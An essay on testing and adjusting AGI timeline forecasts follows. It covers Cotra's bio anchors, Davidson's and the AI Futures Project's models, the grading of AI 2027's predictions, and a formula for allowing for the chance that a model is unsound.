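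Different guesses about a model's inputs can produce almost any forecast a reader is likely to hold. When Davidson centred his distribution of AGI requirements on $10^{36}$ FLOP, his simulations gave a median date of 2043. He knew that some people considered that requirement too high, so he ran the same equations with a median of about $10^{31}$ FLOP, and the date moved to 2033. In this respect the model is a structured opinion. It shows which dates follow from which beliefs about the requirement, but readers still have to judge the requirement for themselves.

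Some critics think modellers shouldn't publish such numbers. In a discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, one participant saw some value in Cotra's exercise as private research but thought it was a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats. While writing a report in 2015 on the future market for carbon fibre in cars, this participant had explained to their bosses that no available method would give a usable number.

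The critic of Davidson's code worries that when a large funder publishes a mathematical model with more than 200 pages of explanation, people will start from its headline date, express their disagreements as different parameter values, and forget to ask whether the equations are right.

The best argument for publishing a model is that people can only challenge guesses that are stated. People's views about when AGI is coming contain guesses about computation, data and missing ideas even if nobody publishes a model. Because Epoch published the code, a critic could find the automation curve, calculate its effect and try a different one.

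The argument is weaker for assumptions that the modellers haven't noticed. The AI Futures Project hadn't realised that its 2025 model ignored diminishing returns to software research, so it could hardly have listed that assumption among the parameters. Publishing the equations can expose such an assumption, but only to readers with the time and skill to work through them.

A model can also lead its builder to override their intuition, but intuition can still affect the forecast through the model's parameters. In December 2025 Kokotajlo felt strongly that the automated coder was no more than five years away, but his model gave a later date. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later. A few months afterwards, his impression of Claude Opus 4.6 led him to lower one of the parameters, the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, which helped move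 the forecast earlier again.

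## Testing a model and adjusting for what it leaves out

If a modeller's judgement can enter through the parameters, an obvious check is to change each one and see how far the forecast date moves. Cotra encouraged this by discussing which parameters mattered most and giving readers controls for changing them. Even so, Astral Codex Ten points out that her model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects, largely because her figure for algorithmic progress was far too low.

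### Why the controls didn't reveal the weak number

Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified part of the problem in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Cotra drew the training requirement from a very wide distribution, but she used fixed halving times for the price of computation and for the amount of computation that algorithms need. Fixed inputs can't widen the spread of a simulation's results, so anyone tracing the uncertainty in her range of dates would have attributed it to the training requirement and overlooked the growth rates. Readers could change the rate of algorithmic progress themselves, but they had to guess which values were plausible.

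Cotra had enough evidence to give a range for the rate of algorithmic progress. Besides the study of image classifiers, she cited a colleague's reading of a 2013 survey of six fields, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months. If physical computation grows 1.9-fold a year, effective computation takes about 32 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at the slow end of that range and 22 at the fast end. A sensitivity analysis would have shown that algorithmic progress alone could move the date by ten years, which might have persuaded her to spend more time on estimating it.

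A distribution probably wouldn't have given her the right answer, though. Epoch AI's later figure of threefold a year means a halving about every seven and a half months, which is well outside the range and cuts the wait to 16 years. Replacing a fixed number with a distribution helps only if the distribution is wide enough to include the true value, and people tend to make their distributions too narrow.

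Hobbhahn's version used a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years and put more weight on the lower anchors. This moved the median from 2052 to 2036, and the 10th percentile from about 2032 to about 2025. He changed several inputs at once, so these dates don't show how much of the shift came from algorithms.

### Changing the equations

Testing a model's equations requires replacing them. Kwa replaced those of the AI Futures Model with a simpler set that has eight parameters instead of 33. His version leaves out research taste, superexponential horizons, and full automation, but its forecast was still about 2032, so he concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

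Comparing a model with a second one is a stronger test than moving a slider, because the second model can leave out the assumptions that critics dislike. But the comparison can't test what the two models share, such as effective compute and the growth equation for algorithms.

Modellers sometimes find a bad equation in their own model. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed that AI research was going about as fast as it would with no help from AI. This was harmless when AI hardly helped, but once it did help, the model underestimated how much effective compute had grown while time horizons were lengthening. The model therefore also underestimated how much more effective compute it would take to lengthen them further, and would have predicted the automated coder too early. Users couldn't have found the mistake by changing the parameters, because it was in how the program fitted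 the parameters to the data.

Modellers can make some structural assumptions easier to test by turning them into parameters. A physicist who commented on the December 2025 model objected to horizons growing to infinity, because a software engineer might spend ten years of a career writing software, so an AI that reliably does ten-year tasks is already superhuman with a finite horizon. Kokotajlo disagreed but thought the view was reasonable, and the AI Futures Project had already let users choose it by setting one parameter to 1. Such parameters only help with disputes that the modellers anticipated.

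### Running the model on the past

In a backtest, the modeller fits the model to the data available in some earlier year and compares its predictions with what happened next. Backtests work well for steady trends. For example, a modeller can fit a curve to chip prices up to 2022 and check whether it predicts the prices of 2026. Even a crude backtest can expose a mistake. When titotal ran the *AI 2027* equations backwards, he found they implied that AI was slowing research down in 2022.

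The feedback loop between AI and AI research is much harder to test this way, as Kwa conceded in his note for METR, because AI did so little research before 2025. With the middle values of his parameters, an AI that can do 10% of research tasks speeds up research by about 2%. Estimates of algorithmic progress for the same years differ by far more than that. A model with no feedback loop would fit the data just as well, so a good fit isn't evidence for the loop.

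The first useful data came in November 2026, after METR investigated AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

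That allows a rough test of Kwa's model. With his middle values, it predicts that AI can do about 56% of research tasks by November 2026 and speeds up research about 1.2-fold. To reach METR's central estimate of 1.7-fold, AI would have to do about 92% of the tasks, which the model doesn't predict until 2029. If METR's estimate is right, then either AI does far more of the research than Kwa assumed or automating part of it helps more than his equation allows. But the low end of METR's range is also about 1.2-fold, which is consistent with his model.

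There are reasons not to rely on the central estimate yet. METR measured progress partly with models that Anthropic hasn't released, so outsiders can't repeat the test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about recursive self-improvement, the blogger thezvi notes that one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace could also explain the data from the public models alone. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, though these largely determine whether the acceleration can continue. Naam reads the data from OpenAI and Google as showing much slower progress on real research tasks. But METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't looking for evidence to confirm one.

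### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo took some confidence from the agreement between the AI Futures Project's three anchors in August 2026, because he had guessed the parameters without working out which dates they implied.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain when several arguments are better than one. They discuss the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate at once. They also argued that if it didn't, and could grow fast enough to be dangerous, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed stars astronomers can still see. The second argument relies on the observation that those stars still exist, so it still works if the theories of evaporation are wrong.

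The three anchors aren't nearly as independent, because they share equations and authors. If the model's projection for chips is too high, for example, all three dates will be too early.

The group has also admitted that its existing views may have influenced its parameters. Ord and colleagues call this expectation bias and say it has affected many great scientists. Kokotajlo could have been biased without doing the exact calculation. Someone who knows that revenue is growing about sixfold a year and expects an automated coder in two years may find a threshold about 36 times today's revenue more natural than one 1,000 times higher.

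Suppose each of three methods typically misses the true date by three years. If their errors are independent, the average of the three forecasts typically misses by 1.7 years. If the correlation between the errors is 0.8, the average misses by 2.8 years, which is only slightly more accurate than using one method.

In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report in November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If they are right, the date that all three anchors gave in August was too late.

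Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and splitting an assessment between a team that tries to be objective and a team that tries to show that the danger is real. With less effort, the modellers could also have a different person set the parameters for each anchor without seeing the others' results. Agreement between the anchors would then be more surprising, and so better evidence.

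### Grading AI 2027

A more demanding test is to write down detailed predictions and check them later. The *AI 2027* scenario contains many, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares them with events. For each number in the scenario, it estimates how fast progress has been relative to the prediction. A score of 100% means that progress is on schedule, and 50% means that it is half as fast as predicted.

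The overall score for 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. The graders then allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

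The individual scores vary a great deal. *AI 2027* predicted that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, while its valuation rose more slowly than in the scenario. The overall score therefore depends on how the graders combine the results:

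| Method | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Group the predictions by subject, then combine the groups | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the individual predictions | 84% |
| August 2026 update, depending on metrics and method | 70% to 90% |

Seven of the 15 predictions for 2025 concerned computation, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally raises the score to 84%. The graders preferred to combine groups because they cared less about how many chips companies would have than about what AI could do with them. That is a good reason, but someone with a different theory of AI progress could defend equal counting just as easily.

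By August, the graders had dropped some old predictions, including the one about SWE-bench that had failed badly, and had begun to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. The later rise to 70% to 90% therefore also doesn't simply mean that AI sped up.

The time horizon score depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon grew slightly faster than in a typical simulation in which coding was automated on the scenario's schedule, for a score of 104%. But the score is only 66% when that growth is compared with the mistaken graph the forecasters originally shared.

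The strangest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A review on the blog Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast and pointed out that it had scored only 17%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the score was low mainly because they had changed their minds about where the speed-up stood when they published the scenario. For example, if they had predicted a rise from 1.2x to 1.4x and later decided that the real rise was from 1.0x to 1.2x, the speed-up would have risen exactly as fast as predicted but only reached the scenario's starting point.

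By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. A measure that can go from far behind schedule to ahead of it within nine months isn't a reliable guide to whether the scenario is on track. AI may have improved that quickly, but at least part of the change came from better measurement.

A forecast's score also means little without other forecasts to compare it to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of such forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake about the benchmark but was much closer on revenue, at least for OpenAI.

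None of these grades tests the scenario's most controversial claim, that automating AI research leads to superintelligence within about a year. The Second Thoughts review argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slower, messier progress make much the same predictions until AI is nearly as capable as people. Lifland replied that some evidence would separate the two views earlier, but only if people collected and interpreted it carefully. Being right about OpenAI's revenue in 2025 is only weak evidence about what AI researchers will achieve in 2027.

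### The chance that the argument is wrong

These checks leave a forecaster with a model that has passed some tests and may still be wrong. Ord and colleagues give a formula for taking this into account. Let $X$ be the event, and let $A$ mean that the argument for the forecast is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The model gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The forecaster also has to estimate the probability that the argument is sound and the probability of the event if it is not.

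Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by 2030. The forecaster thinks the model has a two-thirds chance of being sound, and would otherwise say 40%. The adjusted forecast is

$$0.70 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.40 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.60$$

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for tiny probabilities, where it can make an enormous difference. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and the chance of disaster in that case is one in a thousand, then the overall chance is about one in a million. The formula also changes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043. Someone who is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the chance at 20% if it were not, should say about 2.4%, six times as high.

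Ord and colleagues note that a one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is unsound hardly changes moderate probabilities. That chance is far higher for AGI models, so their moderate probabilities need adjusting too.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by separating the background theory, the model built on it and the calculations. A forecast of AGI can be wrong in any of the three. The premise that enough computation would produce AGI is part of the theory. The *AI 2027* modellers made a modelling mistake when they left out diminishing returns to research, and a calculation mistake when they misplaced a geometric mean. If a forecaster gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance of being adequate given that the theory is, and the calculations a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three hold is about 65%.

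"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the question. The same model might be adequate for predicting whether an automated coder will arrive before 2040 but not for choosing between 2028 and 2030. A forecaster who wants a more precise date should therefore give the model a lower chance of being adequate.

The fallback is usually the hardest number to choose. The forecaster still knows about growing revenue, better coding agents and everything else that led people to build the model, so the fallback isn't the same as the forecast of someone who has never heard of the model.

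### How forecasters make the adjustment

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their model's output by judgement, without using this formula. In August 2026, Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because he thought the original figures were too confident. If the model had a two-thirds chance of being sound, the formula would imply fallbacks of 40% and about 60%. Other combinations would give the same results, but even with a fallback of zero, going from 70% to 60% requires at least a 14% chance that the model is unsound.

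Halstead expected AI companies to spend more than the model assumed, and he cited early results suggesting that AI was already as good as human experts at choosing research directions, at least on tasks with checkable answers. But he also noted that companies might struggle to make AI trustworthy enough to work alone, and that there might be problems nobody has thought of.

In December 2025, Lifland shifted his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. His main reasons were possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. Kokotajlo made the smallest adjustment. In August he accepted the model's median but moved it one month earlier, because progress seemed to be about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

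Moving the date and lowering the probabilities have different effects. Moving every date later makes an early arrival less likely, but the formula makes it more likely if the model gives a 2% chance of arrival within a year and the fallback is 5%. Doubt about a model should usually widen the range of dates in both directions. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky made the same point about Cotra's report. He argued that transformative AI might arrive much later than the report predicted, because some tasks may be almost impossible to learn by trial and error, or much sooner, through a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience.

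Forecasters seem to find delays easier to imagine than speedups. Hobbhahn moved his median from 2036 to 2041 to allow for wars, pandemics and unknown problems, but by December 2023 it was 2030 or earlier. Lifland's earlier model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he chose 2030 to allow for unknown problems. He was still glad he had in August 2026, but three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system, in 2027. Neither man's later forecast has come true yet, but their new dates imply that both adjustments went in the wrong direction. In his review of Cotra's model, Alexander criticises people who treat a forecast's flaws as a reason to relax, since the flaws might mean that AGI is closer than forecast.

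The blogger thezvi has changed his forecast less than some others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He also thinks much of the sudden change comes from people catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

Halstead's adjustment to takeoff speeds is easier to check than a hand-drawn correction. AI's effect on chip production would make very long takeoffs unlikely, but the model leaves it out. So he gave the takeoff in each simulation a randomly chosen maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for steps in real research that can't be hurried. These numbers are guesses, but another forecaster can change them and run the simulation again.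 Lifland made a similar correction directly, raising the chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%.

### Averaging a model with a panel

A forecaster can use an expert panel's estimate as the fallback. The formula then averages the model's and the panel's probabilities, weighting the model by the chance that it is sound. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If a model of the same milestone gives 80%, a forecaster who weights the two equally should forecast 50%.

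The forecaster should average probabilities, not dates. The midpoint between a model's median of 2030 and a panel's median of 2057 is about 2043. But the model implies that AGI will probably arrive long before then, and the panel's forecast implies that it probably won't have arrived by then. The midpoint doesn't show this disagreement, whereas an average of the two probability distributions keeps a substantial chance of both outcomes.

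People have long combined models and surveys informally. Karnofsky based his forecasts partly on an expert survey and on the reports by Cotra and Davidson. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* interprets the survey as giving a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2036, Cotra's report as giving 18%, and Davidson's as giving 8%. The simple average is 17%, but there is no obvious reason to weight the three sources equally, and Davidson deliberately left out evidence that the other two include.

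Using a panel's forecast as the fallback also counts some evidence twice, because some panellists have read the models and partly believe them. They would answer differently if they learned that the models were unsound, so the correct fallback could be lower than the panel's forecast. It could also be higher, if the panellists have been as slow to react to new evidence as the surveys suggest.

A forecaster could set the weights by track record, comparing a model's and a panel's predictions of next year's time horizons, AI company revenue and training budgets, then giving more weight to whichever was more accurate. Compared with the 2022 tournament, Cotra's forecast of training costs would have gained weight and her forecast of algorithmic progress would have lost it, so each part of a model should probably be weighted separately. Track records would help least with the feedback loop, which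 neither models nor panels have had much chance to predict.
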